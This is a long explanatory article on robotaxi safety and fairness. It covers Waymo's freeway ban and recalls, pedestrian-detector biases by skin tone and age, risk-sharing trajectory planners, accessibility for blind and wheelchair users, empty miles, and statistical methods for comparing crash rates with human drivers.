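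Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and it has long pointed to its low overall crash rate. The lack of injuries is real but weak evidence of safety. If one in ten entries into closed lanes led to a crash, eleven entries in a row would still pass without one about 31 per cent of the time. Because these entries are rare, they could hardly affect a crash rate calculated over all of Waymo's miles, even though they put road workers in particular at risk.

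Waymo's nationwide pause ended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. On November 20 the company issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Cars could stop for an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped, much as they had done with school buses. Rivers found that Waymo had corrected this before filing the recall. Hogan lists harder cases that remain, such as a car losing sight of the officer or being waved through a red light by someone who is not an officer.

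The other recall, over the closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent remedy at the end of November. For now Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, except for tests with a trained specialist at the wheel. Rides on ordinary streets continue. The DMV has not said when it will decide whether to lift its ban.

Withdrawing from freeways is a fallback applied to thousands of cars at once. It protects road crews but lengthens passengers' trips. A ten-mile trip takes 10 minutes at 60 mph and 24 minutes at 25 mph. Withdrawing also moves cars onto streets with crossings and cyclists, so some of the risk that the order removed from construction workers may reappear there.

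## Who bears the risk when crashes fall on average?

Total injuries can fall while injuries to one group of road users rise. Suppose, as an invented example, that traffic in a city injures 100 people a year, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. AVs then replace many human drivers, and the total falls to 55. Injuries in vehicles drop from 80 to 30, but injuries to pedestrians rise from 20 to 25. The average resident is much safer, while someone who walks everywhere faces 25 per cent more risk.

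A risk transfer occurs when total harm falls but some group's risk rises. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a lower total is necessary but not enough. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that an AV that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. They also imagine a case in which traffic deaths halve but everyone who dies is a child getting on or off a school bus.

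Risk can shift from one group to another without anyone intending it. Engineers who raise the braking threshold to prevent rear-end crashes protect people in vehicles, but their cars will fail to brake for more pedestrians. Koopman and Widen also describe a shift over time, in which today's road users face extra risk so that companies can learn to make cars safer for future road users.

A rise in one group's injuries may also be due to chance. Even if the pedestrians' true risk in the example had not changed, they would suffer 25 or more injuries in about 16 per cent of years.

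### Least harm, or nobody worse off

Suppose engineers could choose among three designs for the same city.

| | Injured in vehicles | Injured on foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Design A | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Design B | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Design C | 60 | 12 | 72 |

Someone who wants the least total harm picks A, because an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it and B injures five more people each year. Most people ride on some days and walk on others. If everyone split their travel between riding and walking in the same proportions, A would lower everyone's risk, leaving little to object to. But children, and people who can't afford a car or a robotaxi, walk more than they ride.

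Someone who thinks no group should end up worse off rejects A and picks B, which has the lower total of the two remaining designs. On this view, pedestrians should not suffer more injuries to make passengers safer, because pedestrians did not choose the cars and gain little from them.

Someone who gives priority to vulnerable road users picks C. Moving from B to C spares eight pedestrians but injures twenty more people in vehicles, so the choice makes sense only if one pedestrian injury counts for more than 2.5 injuries in a vehicle. Severity could account for part of that ratio, since people on foot tend to suffer worse injuries in the same crash.

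Whether a design meets the rule that no group may be worse off also depends on how people draw the groups. Suppose design B leaves the number of injured pedestrians at 20, but the number of adults among them falls from 16 to 12 and the number of children rises from 4 to 8. B passes if the groups are pedestrians and riders, but fails if pedestrians are split into adults and children. Using smaller groups reveals more transfers of risk, but chance has a larger effect on their injury counts.

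Official guidance in Europe mostly weighs against design A. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, a German government ethics commission said in 2017 that AVs must cause less harm than human drivers, should minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, and must not have software that chooses which people to hit when a crash is unavoidable. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls, which would rule out A. It also recommended that AVs adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, which points towards C. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in the UK, recommended avoiding risk transfers to vulnerable groups.

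Koopman and Widen's own objection to A is largely that they predict the public won't accept it. They may well be right, but an unpopular policy can still be the one that injures the fewest people. The objection about consent is stronger, though its strength depends on how little the people who gain overlap with the people who lose.

### Which pedestrians does the software miss?

Risk can also shift from one kind of pedestrian to another, because people the software often misses get less protection. To measure this, researchers mark the people in street photographs by hand and sort them into groups. They then calculate the miss rate, which is the share of each group that a detector fails to find.

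Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, ran an early test of whether detectors work equally well for people with different skin tones. They used eight versions of two research detectors and photographs from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. A detector draws a rectangle around each person it finds, and the test counts the person as found if that rectangle overlaps enough with one drawn by hand. When the test required a close overlap, the detectors scored 67.1 per cent on average for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 per cent for darker-skinned people. When it required less overlap, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4 per cent. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but drew less exact rectangles around darker-skinned people. This can put a person in slightly the wrong place, though a car would usually still brake.

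The sample also had only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score for that group could be wrong by up to 17 points, more than the gap they found. To confirm a gap of five points, they would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

The training photographs contained about three and a half times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so errors on the lighter-skinned group had more influence on training. When the researchers tripled the penalty for errors on darker-skinned people, the strict score for that group rose from 53.5 to 58.3 per cent. The score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4 per cent, so most of the gap remained.

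Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test, described in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, of eight research detectors on 8,311 images. They reported a miss rate 7.5 percentage points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians, but two of the detectors produced almost all of that difference. Those two each missed 39 per cent of darker-skinned people, compared with 8 and 11 per cent of lighter-skinned people. The average gap across the other six was about a quarter of a percentage point.

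The team later revised the study and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the revised version, the average gap is 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The two detectors that had shown huge gaps now miss slightly fewer darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned ones in dry weather. The earlier result therefore probably came from how the team ran the test, and the original title does not reflect the evidence well.

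The gap between adults and children remained after the revision. The detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, but the gap stayed about the same when the team removed up to four-fifths of the adults. Sex made little difference by day. The first version found that the detectors missed 40.1 per cent of women and 36.6 per cent of men at night, and the revised version also found that they missed women more often.

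Li and colleagues think children are harder to detect mainly because they are small and fill less of the image. Suppose a detector needs a person to reach a certain height in the image, and an adult 1.7 metres tall reaches it at 50 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches it only at about 32 metres, almost exactly the distance a car with a latency of 151 milliseconds needs to stop from 45 mph. The car would stop about 18 metres short of the adult but would have no margin for the child.

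These figures don't show how often a robotaxi misses a child. The detectors are public research models working on single photographs from one camera, while a robotaxi captures many successive images of the same child and often has lidar and radar as well. The comparison between groups is more informative than the miss rates, but it too may come out differently in a company's own software.

A detector with a smaller gap can also be worse for both groups. The detector CSP missed about 37 per cent of adults and 50 per cent of children, a gap of 13 points. Another, Cascade R-CNN, missed about 5 per cent of adults and 27 per cent of children, a gap of more than 21 points. A regulator who looked only at the gap would choose CSP over Cascade R-CNN, even though CSP misses nearly twice as many children.

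Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors did worse on people seen from the side, as pedestrians typically are when crossing the road, and on people standing with their legs together, as they typically do when waiting at the kerb. Hiding the lower body, as a parked car can when someone steps out from behind it, reduced detection more than hiding the head. When a person's ankle was out of sight, the miss rate rose by about 30 percentage points for one detector and about 9 for Cascade R-CNN, which had the fewest misses and the smallest differences between groups.

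The effect of the confidence threshold also varied between detectors. Raising it from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of people one detector missed from 7 to 61 per cent, but Cascade R-CNN's rate rose only from 1 to 11 per cent.

Such photographs make it hard to tell what causes a difference between groups. People in one group may stand further away or appear more often at night. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that small sets of real photographs cannot separate these explanations. Khoshkdahan and colleagues partly address this by repeating their comparisons on pedestrians who appear larger in the image, most of whom are nearer.

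### Human drivers are not neutral either

A defender of AVs can reply that human driving already spreads risk unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a US study in which drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians, who waited 32 per cent longer to cross than white pedestrians. People who wait longer may lose patience and step into a gap in traffic that is too short.

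This is a good reply to anyone who treats human driving as a fair starting point. It also exposes a weakness in the rule that no group may be worse off, because an AV that kept Black pedestrians waiting 32 per cent longer would satisfy that rule. Such an AV would not meet the European recommendation to reduce existing inequalities.

But the reply doesn't show that AVs will be fairer, since software can learn the same habits. Yoldas and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models of the kind some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They wrote text descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then added one personal detail and changed nothing else. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop for 92 per cent of pedestrians when the description did not mention their sex, 61 per cent of those described as female, and only 10 per cent of those described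 as paralysed. The description stated that the paralysed person was trying to cross, though the model may have inferred that such a person could not be about to step out.

Other models did much better. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95 per cent of the paralysed pedestrians and for at least 99.6 per cent of people with any other disability label. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with differences between groups of around half a percentage point. In a separate test with photographs, one model stopped for 7 per cent of the people it judged to have the fairest skin and none of those it judged to have the darkest, but a model that stops for so few people could not drive a car. These were general-purpose models reacting to text and still images, so the results are a warning to developers but don't show how robotaxis behave.

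On average, the models stopped more often when a description contained no personal details, so developers could filter out such details before the software decides. Image-describing models make this difficult. When Yoldas and colleagues had one describe the scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being asked. Safeguards can also hinder audits. GPT-4o refused to guess personal characteristics from photographs, so the team could not use it in that test.

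Software bias is easier to find than human bias, because a tester can run the same scene twice and change only the pedestrian. But until a company corrects the bias, pedestrians may find it harder to avoid. If each human driver stops six times in ten, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the next three will stop for a pedestrian. If the next three cars run the same software and it misjudges that pedestrian, probably none of them will stop.

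### A planner that shares out risk

Planning software affects how risk is shared even if nobody designed it to, because every path past a pedestrian puts some people in more danger and others in less. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this division explicit. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path:

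risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The probability comes from predictions of where everyone will move. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on how likely a serious injury was in US crash records. It depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 25 mph hits a stationary 75-kilogram person, the person's speed changes by 24 mph and the car's by 1 mph. The model excludes age and sex by design. This stops the planner from valuing one person above another, but it also means the planner doesn't account for how easily an elderly person is injured.

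The planner then gives each path a risk score, in which lower is better:

score = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm − w_B × responsibility

- Average risk is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of people. Minimising it alone would give the least total harm.
- Inequality is the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
- Worst harm is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the people who are worst off.
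- Responsibility reduces the weight of risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero.

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle counts. The planner also adds costs for discomfort and lost time, and avoids any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative.

Suppose the car can pass the figure at the kerb in two ways, with risks in invented units.

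| Path | Passenger | Pedestrian | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Move over | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

If only average risk counts, the car keeps to its lane. If inequality in risk counts as much as the average, the car moves over, and the passenger and the oncoming driver take on some of the pedestrian's risk. Slowing down might reduce the risk to all three, but the passenger's trip would take longer.

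With equal weights, however, the score improves when the safest person's risk rises, even though nobody gains. Philosophers call this levelling down. With n people in the scene, raising that person's risk by one unit adds 1/n to the average but reduces the inequality by 2/n. The planner avoids levelling down if w_E is no more than half of w_B. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests only as an illustration, and they think society should agree on the real values.

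Researchers ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the 100 highest risks to the AV were similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because they suffer more harm in any crash.

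The crashes in the simulation support this only partly. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk estimates. That is plausible, but the main benefit is still a reduction in estimated risk. Other researchers have since used three of the same principles in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) to train driving software by rewarding good outcomes instead of scoring every path by a fixed formula.

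Geisslinger and colleagues did not test the responsibility term, the most contentious part of their proposal, because the simulated road users never reacted to the AV. They want the term to deter people who know that AVs will stop from stepping in front of them. But a child who runs into the road also breaks a rule, so the term would give the child's safety less weight when the child is in the most danger. They admit that a careless person differs from someone running for their life, and that software can't be expected to tell them apart.

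The planner also scores risk only for people the car has detected. Its estimates allow for uncertainty about where those people will move, but not for pedestrians the detector has missed. If detectors miss children more often than adults, even a planner with perfectly chosen weights will protect children less.

### Overtaking a cyclist

Most of these choices arise in ordinary traffic. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 AV experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They showed the experts a video of an AV behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line barred overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting.

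Only one expert, who specialised in law, said the AV should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should cross the line and overtake. The experts gave safety priority throughout and thought traffic law could give way when obeying it makes things worse, but they disagreed about what safety required. Some thought overtaking was riskier, while others argued that a car following closely stresses the cyclist and that a queue of frustrated drivers creates its own dangers.

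Geisslinger and colleagues use a similar scene to explain their limit on acceptable risk. Their planner stays behind the cyclist because overtaking exceeds the limit. Travelling at 15 mph instead of 30 adds two minutes to every mile of the passenger's trip. Overtaking saves that time but puts some risk on the cyclist and on anyone who appears in the opposite lane.

On fairness, one expert said that pedestrians should receive the same consideration as people inside the vehicle, whatever their wealth or social identity. Another said that safety features should not be reserved for people who can pay for premium systems. Both principles are hard to apply to the cyclist, who may or may not prefer a wide, quick pass to being followed for a mile. Suryana and colleagues suggest also including groups such as regulators, insurers and urban planners in future interviews, but they don't list cyclists.

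## Who gets the service, and who bears its costs?

A safe robotaxi service can still exclude people. In 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, set four goals for driverless ones, which Cruise (2021) listed in its permit application: protect passengers; extend the benefits to all Californians, including disabled people; improve transport, particularly in low-income communities; and cut emissions. But the commission chose not to set standards for accessible service, as an opinion article in Streetsblog California (2020) pointed out. Companies therefore largely determined who could use the service through their choices of streets, vehicles and hardware.

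### Where the cars go

Before starting service in a district, an operator such as Waymo maps the streets in detail, tests its cars there and finds somewhere nearby to charge and clean them. Much of this costs the same whether people there take 100 rides a day or 10,000, so companies have a reason to start where many people will pay for rides.

Rides also cost more to provide in sparse districts. If idle cars are spread at random, the nearest is on average 1/(2√n) miles away in a straight line, where n is the number of idle cars per square mile. With 100 idle cars in 100 square miles, that distance is half a mile. Spreading the same cars over 400 square miles doubles the distance to a mile, and doubles the wait and the unpaid driving too. Keeping waits short in the outer districts takes more cars, which then stand idle for longer.

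Waymo's service areas vary widely in size. As of April 2026, they covered about 315 square miles in Phoenix, 120 in Los Angeles and 25 in Houston (Electrek, 2026). The October expansion added Manhattan Beach and La Jolla, which are wealthy, but Lambert also lists Clairemont in San Diego and a near-doubling of coverage in eastern Orlando. These examples are too few to show whether expansion favors wealthy areas.

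Human drivers set a high standard for coverage. Morris (2018) described a study of Lyft data in which the company's drivers reached 99.8 per cent of Los Angeles, and people in low-income areas took more trips per head than people elsewhere. One likely reason is that drivers start from home, which spreads their cars around the city (Streetsblog California, 2026), whereas a robotaxi starts from wherever its owner keeps it.

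Direct evidence on robotaxi coverage by income or race is scarce, although California collects much of the data needed to study it. Companies with deployment permits must give the CPUC trip data by zip code and census tract. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* counts 1,796 tracts in Waymo's filings for late 2025, about a fifth of the state's total. Matching these tracts with census data would show who lives in them, but the public filings are heavily redacted. The tracker also reports that Waymo filled 95.5 per cent of requests. That figure excludes people who could not request a ride because they live outside the service area.

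In February 2026, 5 per cent of US adults said they had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. A survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas found that people with higher incomes were considerably more likely to have ridden in one, and that riding was most common among people aged 25 to 44. The share who had ridden was 10.2 per cent among men and 4.1 per cent among women.

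Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. Fewer than 5 per cent had used a Waymo and nearly 28 per cent had used Uber or Lyft, according to Daily Trojan's *USC finds new trends in Waymo data* (2026). Black and white residents were more likely than other groups to have used a Waymo, as were younger people and graduates. The sample was 1,280 people, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, so the comparison by race rests on about 60 Waymo users and could easily change with a larger sample. Women were more likely to feel safe from harassment in a Waymo (20.7 per cent) than in an Uber or Lyft (12.6 per cent), which is a benefit for those who can get a Waymo.

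Price probably matters too, but the evidence is thin. State of This City's blog post *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026) puts Waymo's fares 10 to 27 per cent above those of Uber and Lyft.

A subsidy and a public partner can bring autonomous vehicle services to people whom the open market has mostly missed. From September 2019 to March 2020, Waymo's cars, with staff at the wheel, joined a Phoenix transit agency's programme for people who have difficulty travelling. Riders paid the same as for the programme's other options. Waymo (2021) reported that more than half of the participants were 51 or older and 70 per cent had household incomes of $50,000 or less. Because the programme selected these riders, the figures do not show who would choose a Waymo at the normal fare.

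Planners can also build equity into their software. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) modelled a Chicago transit network that included shared AVs, first with an objective that ignored equity and then with one that included it. The second objective improved access to jobs mainly in southern and western areas near the centre, and less in the northern and north-western suburbs.

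### Guide dogs and wheelchairs

Drivers must by law accept guide dogs, but many refuse, a problem that driverless cars solve for many blind people. In an online survey from 2023 and 2024, 73 per cent of ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*). In November 2026 the US Justice Department sued Lyft, alleging that its drivers routinely refuse passengers with wheelchairs and service animals (Moon, 2026, *DOJ lawsuit says Lyft routinely refuses service to passengers with disabilities*).

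Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind told a hearing in Washington, DC, that she "experienced freedom" on her first driverless ride. But in a 2026 American Foundation for the Blind report cited by Kagan-Kans, 49 per cent of blind and low-vision riders called their AV trip fully accessible, compared with 75 per cent of non-disabled riders.

Wheelchair users have gained much less, because no AV on the market is built to take a passenger who stays in a wheelchair. The obstacle is the vehicle's design, so better driving software would not remove it. Electric cars have bulky batteries under the floor that get in the way of a ramp, according to *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch, as CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling, notes, but it cannot carry wheelchairs either.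 Waymo opened its new van, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026). Three weeks later, Fitzgerald reported that no vehicle both met Waymo's specifications and accommodated wheelchairs.

Companies therefore mostly pay human-driven services to carry wheelchair users. Nevada requires driverless operators to provide an accessible vehicle on request. When the state allowed Waymo to run 1,000 cars around Las Vegas in August, the company had no contract with such a service there. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the state to halt the launch. Waymo said it would comply with the law. The state's transportation authority said it did not have to respond to petitions filed after a decision, though Nevada law allows 15 days to file them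 and Brickl had filed within a week. Brickl says contracted rides can cost more and take longer to arrive.

Measurements of those waits depend on which trips are counted. California's law on human-driven ride-hailing sets a response time for 80 per cent of the accessible trips that passengers *request*, but the CPUC used *completed* trips to decide which companies qualified for an exemption, as Streetsblog California (2022) reported. If passengers request 100 trips and a company completes 50, 40 of them on time, it scores 80 per cent on completed trips and 40 per cent on requested ones. For AVs, the CPUC asks companies to count all requests for accessible vehicles, including those they could not fill (*AV Program Quarterly Reporting*). However, people who know that no accessible car will come may stop asking, and the count would miss them.

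Disabled people disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Several blind people supported a bill that would have let robotaxis into Washington, DC, from 2028. Some wheelchair users wanted to keep out companies that didn't yet have accessible vehicles. The city had exempted Uber and Lyft from its rules on accessible taxis, and Kagan-Kans reports that accessible service has got worse since. The council put off the decision until 2027.

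Both groups have a good case. A ban would leave blind passengers with drivers who refuse them, while letting companies operate without conditions would remove much of the pressure to build an accessible vehicle. Requiring human-driven accessible vans at the same fare and with similar waits would help both groups, but it would need funding. California already spends public money on such rides, and the CPUC approved more than $15.4 million for 2026–27.

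### Lidar, cameras and the price of a car

Companies that use lidar argue that different sensors fail in different conditions. If cameras missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and lidar independently missed one in 1,000, both would miss the same person only once in a million. The failures are not fully independent, because a dark coat is hard for both to see, but a second sensor should still help. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman before the lidar did. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is consistent with the argument but doesn't show how much lidar contributes, because Waymo also relies on detailed maps, limited service areas and remote staff.

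Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and does not use lidar. Elon Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, and that software gets confused when sensors disagree. Sensor disagreement is a real engineering problem, but the better argument for cameras is that a cheaper car can reach more people. Lambert puts Tesla's Houston service area at roughly 250 square miles in October 2026, ten times Waymo's area there in April. Those figures do not show how many cars serve each area or how safely they drive. The two companies cannot be compared on these measures in California, because Tesla operates there under an ordinary charter permit with none of the public reporting required of Waymo, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

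Leaving out lidar, radar and the extra computing they need saves money, but the saving matters more to a family buying its own car than to a robotaxi passenger. Suppose the equipment adds $10,000 to the price of a car. If a robotaxi lasts 300,000 miles and carries passengers for 56 per cent of them, its operator would recover the money at about 6 cents per passenger mile, or 20 cents on a typical ride. That would hardly change who can afford a trip. A family would have to pay the $10,000 up front. Some lidar units now cost hundreds of dollars, while early ones cost tens of thousands, so cost is a weaker reason to leave lidar out than it was.

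### Electricity for the computer

More sensors and larger models also use more power. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman at MIT calculated in *Data Centers on Wheels* (2023) that powering the computers in a billion AVs, each driving for an hour a day with a computer drawing 840 watts, would produce about as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres did at the time. The computers would use roughly 307 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

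In one scenario, 95 per cent of vehicles are autonomous by 2050 and their computing workload doubles every three years. Hardware efficiency would then have to double more often than every 1.1 years to keep computing emissions below the data-centre level used for comparison. This result depends on a fleet that is still very far off and on how clean the electricity is. Data centres have also grown a great deal since the comparison was made, so it is out of date.

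A single car's computer uses more energy per mile at lower speeds. At an average of 15 mph, an 840-watt computer uses 56 watt-hours a mile, nearly a fifth of the 300 or so that an electric car needs to move. At 60 mph it uses 14. Computing therefore adds most to the energy used per mile in slow city driving, where robotaxis do most of their work.

### Empty cars

A robotaxi also uses energy and road space when nobody is in it. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found that only 53.6 per cent of the 86 million miles Waymo reported in California from August 2023 to December 2025 were driven with a passenger. The average trip involved about 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 without.

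The share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 36 per cent in the first month of service, then levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8, partly because a larger fleet is more likely to have a car near the next passenger. But the miles that cars drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. Earlier research found that Uber and Lyft cars drove empty for more than 40 per cent of their miles, so the empty share is about the same without a driver. Zoox, with a far smaller service, ran empty for 56.7 per cent of its miles in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut, which tracks the state filings.

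An operator can park a waiting car, which takes up kerb space; return it to a depot, which lengthens the next pickup; or keep it driving, which adds to traffic. The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog California that the empty miles seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. His case is stronger on congestion than on crashes. Waymo's cars drive 1.87 miles for every mile with a passenger, which would lower the company's reported reduction in serious crashes from 91 per cent to about 83 per cent for the same amount of passenger travel. An empty car adds as much to congestion as a full one, since it takes up the same road space.

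### Safer miles, and more of them

The philosophers Geary and Danks argue in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* that people should care about total harm, not the rate per mile. In their example, human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles over 3 trillion miles a year, or 30,000 deaths. AVs cut that rate by 10 per cent but make travel easier, so mileage grows by 20 per cent. Deaths rise to 32,400 even though driving is safer per mile.

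The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the size of the safety gain. If safety per mile improves by 10 per cent, 11 per cent more driving cancels the benefit. With Waymo's reported record, passengers would have to travel about six times as far to cancel it, after allowing for empty miles. Extra driving is a much bigger problem for energy use and congestion, because the gains per mile are smaller or absent.

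Some evidence suggests that people travel more when they can use robotaxis. YipitData (2026), a market-research company, followed 268 Uber riders who started using Waymo. Their ride-hailing trips rose from 22.8 per rider in the first half of 2025 to 25.3 a year later, while trips fell among riders who never used Waymo. Uber use fell by about 13 per cent in both groups, so the Waymo rides seem to have been additional trips rather than replacements for Uber rides. However, these riders used ride-hailing unusually often, and the data don't show whether they would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home.

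The kinds of trips robotaxis replace make a large difference to traffic. Fitzgerald cites research finding that about half of ride-hailing trips replace more sustainable ways of travelling, such as public transport. If 100 average Waymo rides replaced 50 private car trips of the same length and 50 journeys by bus, bicycle or on foot, the robotaxis would drive about 626 miles, compared with 168 for the private cars. The bus company would also lose fares, which would matter most to people who can't afford a robotaxi.

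At September's rate of 1.5 million rides a month, driverless cars would cover well under 0.1 per cent of the more than 300 billion miles that Californians drive each year, though they are concentrated in a few crowded districts. Ridership is growing quickly, up from fewer than 200,000 rides a month in May 2024, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024*.

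Some of the extra travel is the benefit companies promised. When Stanley takes a trip she could not have made alone, she adds mileage, just as someone does by riding instead of walking ten minutes. Geary and Danks accept that regulators might reasonably tolerate some additional harm for the sake of people who gain mobility. In surveys so far, though, riders are mostly young and better-off people who usually had other ways to travel.

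## How can anyone tell that a car is safe enough?

The simplest test of an autonomous vehicle is to compare its death rate in crashes with that of human drivers. But deaths are so rare per mile that this comparison takes a very long time to become informative. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 39,345 traffic deaths in 2024 work out to about 1.2 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022 and a range of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

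### How many miles without a death?

Suppose deaths occur at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that its death rate is no higher than 3/n per mile. This is called the rule of three. At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), and setting this to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0. To show a rate no higher than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet therefore needs to drive 250 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving 200 miles a day each would take about 34 years.

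Each death adds to the distance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 250 million miles, and would have none only 5 per cent of the time. A fleet twice as safe would still fail about 78 per cent of the time. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the cars are dangerous.

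The human rate also depends on what is counted. The figure of 1.2 covers people killed on all roads. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, instead counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes and left out freeways. *Rise of the machines* reports 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles of human driving in the places where Waymo operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but human drivers with a rate of 2.2 would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

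The first death in a crash involving a driverless car came shortly afterwards, on January 19, 2025. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, a human-driven SUV hit an empty Waymo and the car behind it at high speed while they were stopped at a red light in San Francisco. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The only available total is from a law firm, Reyes Law, which counts three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026 but does not establish that a Waymo caused any of them.

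If two of the three fatal crashes happened before July, Waymo had two in about 271 million miles, where six would be expected at the IIHS rate for human drivers. If Waymo's true rate were the same as that human rate, it would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time by chance. The result is encouraging but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

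### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can show up much sooner. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, based on the reports it must file with NHTSA. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

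| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,023. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the car was legally parked.

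Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where the cars run. They kept only the data for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so the team raised the human injury rate accordingly.

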